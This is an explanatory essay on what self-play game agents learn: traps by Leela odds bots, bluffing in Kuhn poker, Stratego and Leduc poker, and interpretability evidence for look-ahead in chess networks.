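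In the Jerusalem games, the bot rarely won because its opponent made an obvious blunder. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, it won from complicated positions in which masters eventually overlooked something. The masters who beat it simplified into winning endgames, and all of them had an accuracy of at least 97% on Lichess's computer-calculated measure. When the bot has given up its queen for a knight, it often aims instead for closed positions, where pawns block the way and its opponent may have to give back material to make progress.

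The bot plays in a way that suits the opponents it trained against, even when its human opponent is much weaker. According to Leela Chess Zero, the bot plays as if its opponent could score 50% despite the handicap. If the opening goes badly, it often allows an early draw by repetition. Weaker players accept the draw while stronger ones play on, so the bot's performance rating was higher against titled players (2,417) than against the Jerusalem field as a whole.

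A prepared opponent can also exploit the risky style of the Leela Knight Odds bot. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, one player describes how he steered the bot into an old, sharp opening and won after several failed attempts.

### Engines adapted to weaker partners and opponents

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, measured how much a move loses in theory and how much it gains from other players' mistakes. In their version of chess, each team has a strong engine and a weak one, and a coin toss before every move decides which of them plays. The weak engine on both teams was Maia 1100, which imitates people at about the 20th percentile on Lichess. The strong engine was Leela on one team and an engine adapted to playing with and against Maia on the other.

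They built three such engines. Tree ran a search using only Maia's network. Expector chose the move with the best average winning chances across the possible results of the next two coin tosses. Attuned was a Leela network trained further on games between teams of Leela and Maia, so it learned by a kind of self-play in which a weak player kept making mistakes.

Expector, Attuned and Tree all beat Leela in the team game, with Expector scoring highest at 66.5%. In ordinary chess against Leela, Expector scored only 14%, Attuned 12.5% and Tree 0.5%, so they did not win the team game by being stronger players.

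To find out how the agents won, Hamade and colleagues used a strong engine to calculate how much each move reduced the mover's winning chances. Expector lost an average of 1.37 percentage points per move, compared with 1.16 for Leela. But the Maia on Expector's team lost 3.37 points per move, while the one on Leela's team lost 4.21. Per move, Expector gave up 0.21 points more than Leela through its own choices but gained 0.84 from the difference between the two Maias.

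Some of that gain came from leaving its partner with easier moves. To isolate the effect on the opponent, Hamade and colleagues estimated how much worse the opposing Maia's next move became. It was 1.38 points worse against Expector, 0.54 against Tree and 0.25 against Attuned, while Leela had no such effect. Tree and Attuned, unlike Expector, also influenced the weak players over longer stretches of the game. Attuned's training rewarded results over whole games, which may explain why its influence was less immediate.

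Leela, the odds bots and Attuned all learned from the results of chess games, with the same rules for moving the pieces. An opponent that kept making mistakes made different indirect tactics worthwhile, including some that ordinary self-play would discourage. Neither project fully isolates the opponent's effect, because the odds bots also trained from a different starting position and the team game added coin tosses. A cleaner test would train two copies of one network from the same handicap position, one against itself and one against an imitation human, and count how often each accepts a worse position to invite a mistake.

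An agent can also learn tactics specific to the kind of mistakes its opponent makes. When Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia 1100 with Maia 1900, which imitates stronger players, some engines adapted to the weaker version no longer beat Leela. They suspect that Maia 1900 did not fall for the traps. Engines adapted to Maia 1900 still worked with Maia 1100. Engines adapted to Maia lost when the weak player was instead a version of Stockfish with very limited look-ahead, set to the same playing strength as Maia 1100. Engines adapted to the weakened Stockfish also lost when they had to play with Maia.

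## Why do agents learn to bluff when information is hidden?

The Leela odds bots' traps worked because people made mistakes, but bluffing in poker can work even against an opponent who makes none. If a player bets only with strong hands, every bet reveals a strong hand and a sensible opponent folds. If the player sometimes bets with weak hands too, the opponent has to call some bets to avoid being bluffed out of too many pots. The right bluffing frequency depends on the size of the bets, and in a small enough game you can find it with a few lines of arithmetic.

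### A bluff worked out in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker has three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Two players, Anna and Ben, each put one chip (the ante) into the pot and receive one card. Anna acts first and can check (bet nothing) or bet one chip. If she checks, Ben can check too, and the higher card wins the pot. If he bets one chip instead, Anna must either call by adding a chip or fold and lose her ante. If Anna bets first, Ben has the same choice between calling and folding.

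Suppose Anna always checks at first, as she does in one of the game's equilibria. Ben should bet with the king, because he cannot lose and Anna may call with the queen. He should check with the queen, because Anna would fold the jack, which he beats anyway, and call with the king. The jack loses every showdown, so Ben can win with it only if he bets and Anna folds.

Anna's one difficult decision comes when she holds the queen and Ben bets. The pot then contains three chips, and she has to risk one to win them. Ben is equally likely to have the king or the jack. He always bets the king, and he bets the jack with probability b. Compared with folding, calling gains Anna three chips against the jack and loses her one against the king, so calling is better on average if 3b is greater than 1. If Ben bluffs with the jack one time in three, she does equally well by calling or folding.

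Anna's calling rate also has to make Ben indifferent between bluffing and checking with the jack. If he checks, he loses his ante. Compared with that, a bluff gains him two chips if Anna folds and loses him one more if she calls, so bluffing breaks even when she calls two times in three. When Ben has the jack, Anna holds the king half the time and always calls with it. She therefore has to call with the queen one time in three, because ½ + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔.

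If q is Anna's calling rate with the queen, Ben's average profit per hand over the six possible deals is

(b + q − 3bq) / 6

With b and q both at 1/3, he earns 1/18 of a chip per hand, an advantage he owes to acting second.

If Ben never bluffs, Anna can fold every queen, and his profit falls to zero. She can do better by also betting her kings, since checking them no longer catches any bluffs. If Ben calls those bets with a third of his queens, as equilibrium requires, he loses 1/18 per hand. If he always bluffs, Anna calls with every queen and he loses 1/6. His exploitability is therefore 1/9 if he never bluffs and 2/9 if he always does. Ben can also exploit Anna's mistakes, earning 1/6 by always bluffing if she never calls with the queen, or by never bluffing if she always calls.

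At equilibrium, Ben loses one chip on average with the jack whether he bets or checks, so bluffing gains him nothing on those hands. But because he occasionally bluffs, Anna sometimes has to call with the queen, and each call she makes when he holds the king wins him an extra chip.

### Why ordinary self-play can go in circles

When two agents learn these rates by playing each other, the formula implies that Ben gains by bluffing more whenever Anna calls with fewer than a third of her queens, and Anna gains by calling more whenever Ben bluffs with more than a third of his jacks.

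Suppose Ben starts out never bluffing. Anna learns to fold every queen, which makes bluffing profitable, so Ben learns to bluff with every jack. Anna then learns to call, Ben stops bluffing, and they are back where they started, as when players switch endlessly between rock, paper and scissors. Even if both agents repeatedly make small changes to their bluffing and calling rates, each in the direction that currently wins more, the rates circle the equilibrium and move slightly further from it with each step. A developer who stopped training at an arbitrary moment could end up with an agent that bluffs far too much or far too little.

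In noughts and crosses, once O has learned how to answer X's corner opening, that answer keeps working, but in Kuhn poker the right answer to a bet depends on how often the other player is currently bluffing. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, add that a decision's value depends on what the player would have done if their hidden information had been different. For example, Ben's bet with the jack works only because he also bets when he has the king.

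### Averaging out the swings

Fictitious play, a method from the early 1950s, has each player choose the best reply to the opponent's average behaviour so far. Anna starts calling only when Ben's average bluffing rate rises above a third, and Ben stops bluffing only when Anna's average calling rate rises above a third. Ben still switches between always and never bluffing, and Anna between always and never calling, but in two-player zero-sum games their averages approach equilibrium, so the finished player has to use the average strategy.

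In 2016, Johannes Heinrich and David Silver adapted this idea to neural networks as neural fictitious self-play. One network learned a best reply to the opponents by reinforcement learning, and another approximated the agent's average strategy by learning to imitate its past choices. They tested it on Leduc poker, a small game with one private card per player and one shared card. Their agent approached equilibrium, unlike the common reinforcement learning methods they compared it with.

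Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) also uses averages, but it replaces the best reply with a running record of regrets. Suppose Ben holds the jack and bluffs half the time, and Anna never calls with the queen. A bluff loses two chips against the king and wins one against the queen, for an average of −0.5. A check gives −1, and Ben's current mixture gives −0.75. Compared with that mixture, his regret is +0.25 for bluffing and −0.25 for checking. CFR weights these regrets by how likely the cards and Anna's choices were to produce the situation, then adds them to the totals from earlier rounds. Ben then chooses each action in proportion to its positive total. If this was the first round, he now bluffs with every jack. Once Anna begins to call, his regret for checking grows and he bluffs less. Over many rounds, his average bluffing rate approaches a third.

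The best-known poker programs use forms of CFR. Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 120,000 hands in 2017. Their later program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. Both learned to bluff by playing against themselves, without examples of human play. Pluribus had less theoretical support, because equilibrium play does not guarantee against losses when there are more than two players.

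Programs like these also search during play, and that search has to account for every hand a player might hold. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands. Sokota and colleagues point out that the board game Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of hidden pieces, so the poker methods would require too much computation.

### Damping the swings

DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, used regularised Nash dynamics, which Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) describe in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. The method first changes the rewards so that each player receives a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The players then learn in this altered game until their strategies settle down. Those strategies then become the new reference policy, and the process repeats.

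A simplified version of DeepNash's penalty works in Kuhn poker. Suppose each player receives a penalty equal to a quarter of the squared difference between their current rate and a reference rate, which starts at 50%. DeepNash uses the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities instead, but the effect is similar. The rates settle as follows.

| Round | Ben bluffs with the jack | Anna calls with the queen |
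|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 42% |
| 3 | 25% | 33% |
| 4 | 29% | 29% |
| 5 | 33% | 29% |

The rates still circle the equilibrium, but after four rounds they are only a quarter as far from it as they were at the start. Ben and Anna can also use their latest strategies without averaging over old ones.

Another option is to keep the reference policy fixed and gradually weaken the penalty. Sokota and colleagues did this with Ataraxos, their Stratego program. They started training with a strong pull towards random moves and large changes to the network, and reduced both over time. When they weakened the pull too quickly, Ataraxos improved fast at first but soon played too predictably, which left it less able to learn and often easy to exploit.

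Ataraxos learns by a policy-gradient method, a general type of reinforcement learning that makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. For years, researchers assumed that games with hidden information needed more specialised algorithms. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025; presented at ICLR 2026), Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues tested this assumption in more than 7,000 training runs. Neural methods based on fictitious play, CFR and double oracle did not outperform general policy-gradient methods.

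That comparison is unusually informative because it measured exact exploitability. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026) lists the five games: Liar's Dice, and two versions each of noughts and crosses and the board game Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Some had as many as 30 billion states, counting every possible history of play. According to MIT, the policy-gradient agents had lower exploitability and won the head-to-head games.

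The result applies to neural networks trained on sampled games. It does not show that policy gradients beat the original form of CFR, which works through the whole game tree when the game is small enough. Several of the researchers belong to the Ataraxos team, so they were testing an approach they favoured, though they released their software for others to check.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) provide some independent support in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a policy-gradient agent for a strategy game with hidden information, rewarding it only for winning. After seven days on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Averaging the network's weights over recent versions, a method loosely related to averaging strategies, gave the best results. However, these scores measure strength against people,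 and a strong agent can still be exploitable.

These results now have some theoretical support. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, proved that a policy-gradient method finds an equilibrium of a game with added penalties. "Best-iterate" means that at least one version produced during training comes close to the equilibrium, so the result does not depend on averaging the versions. Because of the penalties, this equilibrium can differ somewhat from that of the original game.

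The randomness of good bluffing also slows learning. Suppose Anna checks the queen, Ben holds the jack, and both play at equilibrium. Anna wins one chip if Ben checks and breaks even on average if he bluffs, so an ordinary training method credits the same check with different results depending on Ben's random choice. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, show that this noise remains even if the agent's value estimates are perfect. Their remedy, which averages over the actions a player might have chosen, lowered exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned alternatives in medium-sized games.

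### Bluffs in Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players can see where enemy pieces stand but not what they are. When two pieces fight, both are revealed, and the higher rank usually wins. One exception is the spy, which is weak but can defeat the highest piece, the marshal, by attacking it.

Perolat and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bluff in DeepNash's games. In a positive bluff, the player plays a piece as if it were stronger than it is. DeepNash once used a hidden scout, one of the weakest pieces, to chase an opponent's high-ranking piece as if the scout were the marshal. The opponent attacked the scout with the spy and lost the spy. In a negative bluff, the player plays a strong piece as if it were weak.

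They identified these bluffs in selected positions where they could see the hidden pieces. This shows that DeepNash made moves that could mislead, but not how often it made them or whether it moved its other pieces differently. If DeepNash chases high-ranking pieces with the marshal and sometimes does the same with a scout, it is doing what Ben does with his king and jack. Researchers could check this by swapping the two pieces in the same position and comparing the network's probabilities for the chase.

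DeepNash's results against people are also less impressive than they first appear. In 2022, it won 42 of 50 games on the online platform Gravon. Sokota and colleagues object that most strong players had already left the site, and that the remaining opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. Those opponents therefore had no reason to look for weaknesses to exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, including to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

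In a harder test in July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had time to prepare between games, and received a bonus for every win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. Niemeijer had a good chance to find any obvious pattern in its bluffing, but 20 games are too few to rule out [weaknesses that an unfamiliar style of play might expose](later).

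Sokota and colleagues estimate that the training cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. The self-play took a week on 16 graphics processors, and training a network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces took four days on four more. They estimate that training DeepNash cost between $3 million and $4.5 million.

Before each move, Ataraxos uses this prediction network to generate plausible arrangements of the enemy pieces. It then plays out its candidate moves in each arrangement, up to 40 moves deep, with its own move network choosing for both sides. It uses the average results to adjust its move probabilities, then picks a move at random according to those probabilities. Ataraxos therefore estimates how well a bluff would work against a copy of itself rather than against people, whereas the Leela odds bots trained against imitation humans.

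The search can go wrong for the same reason. Ataraxos normally penalises its search for moving far from its trained policy. When Sokota and colleagues removed this penalty, the program's rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below its rating of 2,095 without search. They found that the search relied on quirks of its own move network that other opponents did not share.

Ataraxos also varies its setup, surrounding its flag with bombs in about two-thirds of its arrangements. If it always did so, an opponent who found a group of bombs would have a good idea of where the flag was. As with Ben's bets, the opponent can infer less because the program sometimes does something else.

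Press accounts of Ataraxos emphasise its bluffing. Spider's Web's *AI nauczyła się blefować. Najlepsi ludzie nie dali jej rady* reports that the developers analysed its style and found that it uses some popular bluffs less often than people do. The published paper instead credits players with observing that Ataraxos "uses certain bluffs sparingly relative to humans" and uses others that people consider too risky. That passage does not identify the bluffs or give their frequencies. Expert players are well placed to notice an unusual style, but they may remember the most surprising games best. The records of all 20 games against Niemeijer are public, so somebody could count the bluffs, but estimating how often Ataraxos makes each kind would require a much larger sample.

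### Bluffs in chess with hidden squares

Players can bluff in Fog of War chess because they see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. A player can attack the enemy queen with an unprotected rook, and the opponent may not be able to tell whether capturing the rook is safe.

Zhang and Sandholm (2026) present Obscuro, the first program to play this game better than the best humans, in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*. They point out that players have to calculate as in ordinary chess and also consider what the opponent knows and what their own moves signal. Obscuro is mainly evidence about search during play, so it is weaker evidence than Ataraxos about what self-play training teaches. Its strength also doesn't show how much it bluffs, because a program could win by gathering information better or by calculating better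 once it has that information.

### Counting bluffs in Leduc poker

In *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025) counted and compared the bluffs of a CFR agent and a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action and normally takes the one with the highest estimate. The agents trained against each other for 100,000 games, then played another 100,000 for the analysis. They played Leduc poker with a full 52-card deck instead of the usual six cards.

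Their simpler rule counts a raise as a bluff if the player has no pair and a private card below a ten, and counts the bluff as successful if the opponent folds immediately. It probably counts some honest bets as bluffs. A nine is above the middle of the 13 ranks, so before the shared card appears, a player raising with a nine may well have the better hand.

The stricter rule counts a raise as a bluff if the hand is weaker than an observer would expect from the raise and raising has a higher expected value than checking or calling. In practice, Začiragić and colleagues compared each hand with the average strength of hands that led to the same action, and used payoffs in place of expected values. The rule is closer to what players mean by a bluff, but these shortcuts make it approximate.

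By both rules, the CFR agent bluffed more often than the DQN agent, and their bluffs succeeded at similar rates. Začiragić and colleagues conclude that bluffing is an essential part of the game, not of the algorithm. Both agents bluffed, which supports this conclusion, as does the derivation in Kuhn poker. The similar success rates are weaker evidence because the agents played each other, so the rates also depend on how readily each one folded.

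The experiment also can't show how often either agent would bluff at equilibrium, because the agents learned from each other instead of from copies of themselves, and training stopped before their play had settled. They may have bluffed at different rates partly because their algorithms choose actions differently. CFR can bluff with a probability of one-third, for example, while a DQN agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value will either always or never bluff in a given situation. The DQN agent can still vary its play by bluffing with some weak cards and folding others.

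### Does a bluff need intent?

On one view, deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something false, so a program without intentions cannot deceive. Guinness reports in *Here's how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego* that DeepNash's developers think "deception" and "bluff" may refer to mental states that DeepNash cannot have. Začiragić and colleagues describe bluffs by AI agents as a by-product of optimal play rather than psychological manipulation.

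Kuhn poker supports the claim that bluffing doesn't require intent. Each player can face six situations, with two possible actions in each, so a CFR program needs only 24 running totals of regret. None of these totals represents what the opponent believes, and no part of the program is designed to change those beliefs. It still learns to bluff with a third of its jacks, because it adjusts its play according to the payoffs.

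Ben's bluff can mislead Anna, in a narrow sense, even if she understands his strategy perfectly. When she holds the queen, she initially thinks he is equally likely to have the king or the jack. His bet raises her estimate for the king to 75%, which is exactly right on average because three-quarters of the bets she faces with the queen are made with the king. But whenever Ben has the jack, the bet has moved her estimate away from the truth.

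Some people would call that deception whatever produced it. Biologists call a harmless fly's wasp-like stripes deceptive because predators avoid the fly, without assuming the fly intends anything. A bluff likewise works only because the opponent cannot see the card and reacts to what the bet usually means. By this standard, DeepNash deceived its opponent with the scout.

Counting bluffs will not settle the dispute, because the two sides can agree about every move an agent makes. The answer matters mainly for predicting what the agent would do elsewhere. A table of betting frequencies is useless outside its game, but an agent that had learned to track and change what others believe might have a skill it could use in other settings, [such as conversation](later).

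Ataraxos is a harder case than the Kuhn poker program. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) quotes Gabriele Farina, one of Ataraxos's developers, as saying that the program stays calm when its most valuable piece is exposed and does not give away its secrets. Training alone could explain this behaviour, even though the description sounds psychological. If the program moved a threatened marshal differently from other pieces, the copies it trains against would learn to recognise the marshal, and it would lose more games.

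However, the developers also gave the move network information about the opponent's point of view. According to Sokota and colleagues, its inputs include which of its own pieces are still hidden and how likely each piece would seem to the opponent to be a scout, a marshal or any other type. These likelihoods assume that both players arrange and move their pieces at random, so they are only a crude estimate of what a real opponent would believe. Even so, the 24 regret totals don't include this information. Researchers could test whether the network uses it to bluff by changing those inputs while leaving the board the same, and seeing whether its moves change.

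## Do the networks plan ahead or recognise patterns?

AlphaZero and Leela look ahead using a search algorithm that programmers gave them, but their networks can also play without it. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) report in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that one Leela network has a rating above 2,600 on Lichess without search. The network might look ahead by working out future moves internally, or it might rely on heuristics, learned rules of thumb that link features of a position to moves that usually work.

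Suppose a network has learned that a knight attacking the king and queen at once usually wins the queen. In most positions, following this heuristic leads to the same move as looking ahead. But if an enemy bishop in a far corner can capture the knight, a heuristic that depends only on the knight, king and queen still leads to the attack, while look-ahead should detect the capture and rule the attack out. A developer who knew which method an agent used could better predict where its tactics would fail.

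Look-ahead and pattern recognition can be hard to tell apart in practice. A network with thousands of heuristics may have one for distant bishops, and in familiar positions these heuristics could lead it to the same moves as look-ahead. The difference would show only in positions unlike those in training.

### Three ways to examine a network

A network turns a position into move probabilities through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's numbers. AlphaZero's chess network has 20 main layers with 16,384 activations each, and nobody decided in advance what any of them would represent.

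A probe is a small separate model that predicts some fact about a position from the network's activations. To look for mate threats, researchers could collect positions with and without one and record z, the list of activations in one layer, for each. They would then find weights w and a constant b that make w·z + b high when there is a threat and low when there isn't. If the probe also works on new positions, that layer contains the information in an easily readable form, though the network may not use it.

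To test whether a network uses the information in its activations to choose a move, researchers alter those activations while it processes a position and see whether its preferred move changes. They can set some activations to zero, push them in a chosen direction, or replace them with activations from another position, a technique called activation patching.

Researchers can also run behavioural tests, which don't alter the network, by building positions in which a player who understands a concept should choose a particular move. Passing shows that the network can handle those positions, but not how it does so.

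If a network represents a threat as a threat, a probe should be able to read what the opponent could do next from the network's activations. The network should stop defending if that information is erased, or if a small change to the board removes the threat.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), most of them at DeepMind or Google, probed AlphaZero's network for chess concepts throughout a million training steps of 4,096 positions each. They took some concepts, including king safety and threats, from the hand-written scoring function of the Stockfish 8 chess program. They also wrote 116 simpler ones, such as whether a position contains a fork. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on new positions.

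AlphaZero was trained without human games, but the probes could detect many human concepts in its network. From 64,000 training steps onwards, they predicted Stockfish's overall score from the tenth layer with an r² above 0.75, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. For many concepts, the probes' accuracy began to rise at around 32,000 steps.

One probe predicted whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move, and its accuracy rose through the layers. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network looks at least one move ahead and takes the opponent's options into account. They also broke the activations down into recurring patterns without specifying any concepts. One pattern in the third layer appeared to count how many enemy pieces could move to each square, which would help detect threats. However, a checkmate available next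 move is also a fact about the current position, so a large enough set of heuristics could detect it without working through any moves.

A simple probe could read the general score for threats best in an early layer and much less well in later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a simple probe cannot read. A failed probe therefore does not show that a network does not use information about threats.

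The team predicted AlphaZero's value estimates from chess concepts to see when each concept began to matter. Material began to matter at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000. Before he saw these measurements, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, looked at games between versions from different stages of training. He thought the 64,000-step version beat the 32,000-step version mainly because it understood king safety better, while the earlier version underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices. By 128,000 steps, the network sometimes accepted such sacrifices, defended well and won with the extra material. His account fits the idea that in self-play, an attack works only until the defending copy learns to answer it.

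Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactical skills before positional ones. The team had two versions, trained for 32,000 and 64,000 steps, play 1,000 games from sharp openings and 1,000 from quiet ones. The version with more training was 365 rating points stronger in the sharp games and 343 points stronger in the quiet ones. This difference fits Kramnik's view, but it is small, and the team calls it circumstantial evidence.

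When McGrath and colleagues retrained AlphaZero from a different random start, its concepts developed in much the same way, but its opening preferences differed. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black can reply with a knight move, the Berlin Defence, or with a pawn move on the edge of the board. Two of four training runs gave the knight move a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave it less than 8% and the pawn move more than 85%. Chess theorists consider the two moves about equally good, so chance differences early in training may have determined which one each run preferred.

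McGrath and colleagues warn that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies a concept. For example, a probe for mate threats might respond to any exposed king with an enemy queen nearby. It would still do well on new positions from human games, because that pattern usually accompanies a mate threat there too.

### Concepts that search finds first

In the board game Hex, players take turns filling cells, and each tries to connect their own two sides of the board. One useful pattern is the bridge, in which a player could connect two pieces by filling either of two empty cells. If the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other, so the opponent cannot block the connection.

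In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Lovering, Forde and colleagues studied bridges and eight other patterns in a Hex agent trained by AlphaZero's method. They trained probes on 2,500 boards for each pattern, then corrected the probes' accuracy by subtracting that of probes trained on boards with scrambled cells. This removed whatever accuracy a probe could achieve without any meaningful Hex pattern. They also built behavioural tests in which the agent would win if it gave the right replies and lose otherwise.

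The agent with search began to pass these tests earlier in training than its network alone did. By the end of training, the agent could use all the patterns that help a player connect. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search finds concepts before the network learns to encode them. This order is expected, because the network trains on the search's results. The agent may first have to calculate a tactic move by move and later recognise it at once.

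Lovering and colleagues didn't alter the activations, so the study doesn't show that the agent used the information the probes read to pass the tests. In every test, the opponent was also about to complete a winning chain. They acknowledge that an agent could interpret all the tests as a need to interrupt that chain, although its results differed somewhat between patterns.

### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

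Jenner and colleagues went further by altering activations in Leela's network. Its developers had trained it to match the search results of an earlier model, so it learned from self-play indirectly. The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test whether a square matters before any piece has moved there.

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third, counting both sides' moves. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead, its activations for h4 should already affect that choice.

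To find positions that probably required look-ahead, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They discarded those that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, because simple heuristics might be enough to solve them. They also discarded those that the main network got wrong, because it might not represent the correct continuation. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

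For each puzzle, the researchers made a second version with a small change, such as one piece added or removed. They chose changes that strongly affected the main network's move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran the main network on the original puzzle while replacing one square's activations in one layer with those from the changed version.

They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. In layer 10, replacing the activations for the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the square where the first move would land, had an average effect of only 0.55, which would cut 50% to about 37%.

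They also found an attention head, a component that passes information between squares, that often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting a single number in this head to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would cut a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together had a much smaller effect.

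Other heads follow how a particular piece moves. When Jenner and colleagues stopped these heads from passing on what the piece could do after its third move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

These results are hard to explain if the network only matches the current board to a good first move. It uses information about a later move, and the researchers found part of how that information reaches the decision. But they chose positions where look-ahead was likely, so the study does not show how often the network uses it in ordinary games. The selected puzzles also overrepresented sacrifices. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original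 puzzles. The effects were weaker in the other selected puzzles.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found similar but weaker signs of look-ahead for the fifth and seventh moves, and the seventh seemed close to the limit. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines of play. Replacing the activations for the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other line, as one would expect if the network compares continuations.

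The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified also helped with later moves, but mainly in certain arrangements. Its effect was strongest when the player moved to a square, the opponent captured there, and the player then moved somewhere else. It also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. Cruz could not determine whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. It may be partly both, since the head helps connect moves over several turns but depends on the pattern of squares those moves use.

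### When the network discards the right move

Even a network that looks ahead may not act on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studied the same Leela network by applying its final move-selection stage to the activations of earlier layers. This showed which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped at each one. In many puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the winning move, but the final output favoured another.

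The search for these "forgotten puzzles" used the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues, except the requirement that the network solve the puzzle, and found 8,648. The network still showed signs of look-ahead on them. Replacing activations for the third move's square had an unusually large effect, and a probe predicted that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of cases, but in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move, one that neither gives check nor captures.

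Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a preference for safe play had overridden the solution. Using Stockfish's scores for king safety and threats, they found that later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. When they shifted the activations in the second-to-last layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

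On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had previously missed and miss 129 it had previously solved. Pushing the activations in random directions helped much less, so disturbing the network does not by itself explain the improvement. The test supports the idea that a preference for safety is a main cause. However, Stockfish's scores are only a stand-in for whatever the network represents, and these experiments covered only one network.

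In the forgotten puzzles, a heuristic fails because its cues are misleading. Avoiding giving up pieces or exposing the king is sensible in most games, but puzzle designers and players look for the exceptions. Leela's training search would have put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so the training objective did not favour the safe move. Sandmann and colleagues think such positions probably never occurred in training.

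With enough search, the full program also finds the correct move in these puzzles. Some sacrifices by neural chess programs may therefore depend on the search overriding the network's safer choice. A developer who examined only the network's output would underestimate what the whole agent could do. It would also be possible to overestimate the network by finding its look-ahead mechanism and assuming that this always decided the move.

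### Evidence for collections of heuristics

Some of the most detailed evidence for heuristics comes from Othello-GPT, which did not learn by self-play. In Othello, players place discs to trap lines of their opponent's discs, which then change colour. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), researchers trained Othello-GPT on sequences of moves without giving it the rules or showing it the board.

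The network nonetheless learned to track the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that simple probes could read the board state even from a one-layer version, but only deeper versions used that information to make their predictions. A successful probe of the one-layer version would therefore have given a misleading idea of how it worked.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes how part of this works. Many neurons (individual units in the network) follow short logical rules. For example, a neuron might become active when one square is empty and the squares next to it contain a line of enemy discs. Altering these neurons changed the network's predictions in the expected way, although other parts of the computation were spread more widely through the network.

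This shows that many small rules can produce behaviour that looks like an understanding of the game. But it is weak evidence against look-ahead in Leela, because the legal moves in Othello depend on the current board and not on the opponent's future replies. Leela's network learned to match a search that considers those replies.

A chess network with 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers) is a closer comparison. It learned from Stockfish's evaluations of positions, so it is not a self-play agent either. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (NeurIPS 2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues probed the network for six concepts, including control of the centre and well-placed knights. They used standard positions and 240 positions from Chess960, a chess variant in which the back-row pieces start in a random order.

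Probes trained on standard chess were less accurate on Chess960. For example, the accuracy of one type of probe fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for well-placed knights. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than an abstract understanding of the concepts. They describe the drop as 10–20%, but their detailed results show falls of between about 1.5 and 12 percentage points.

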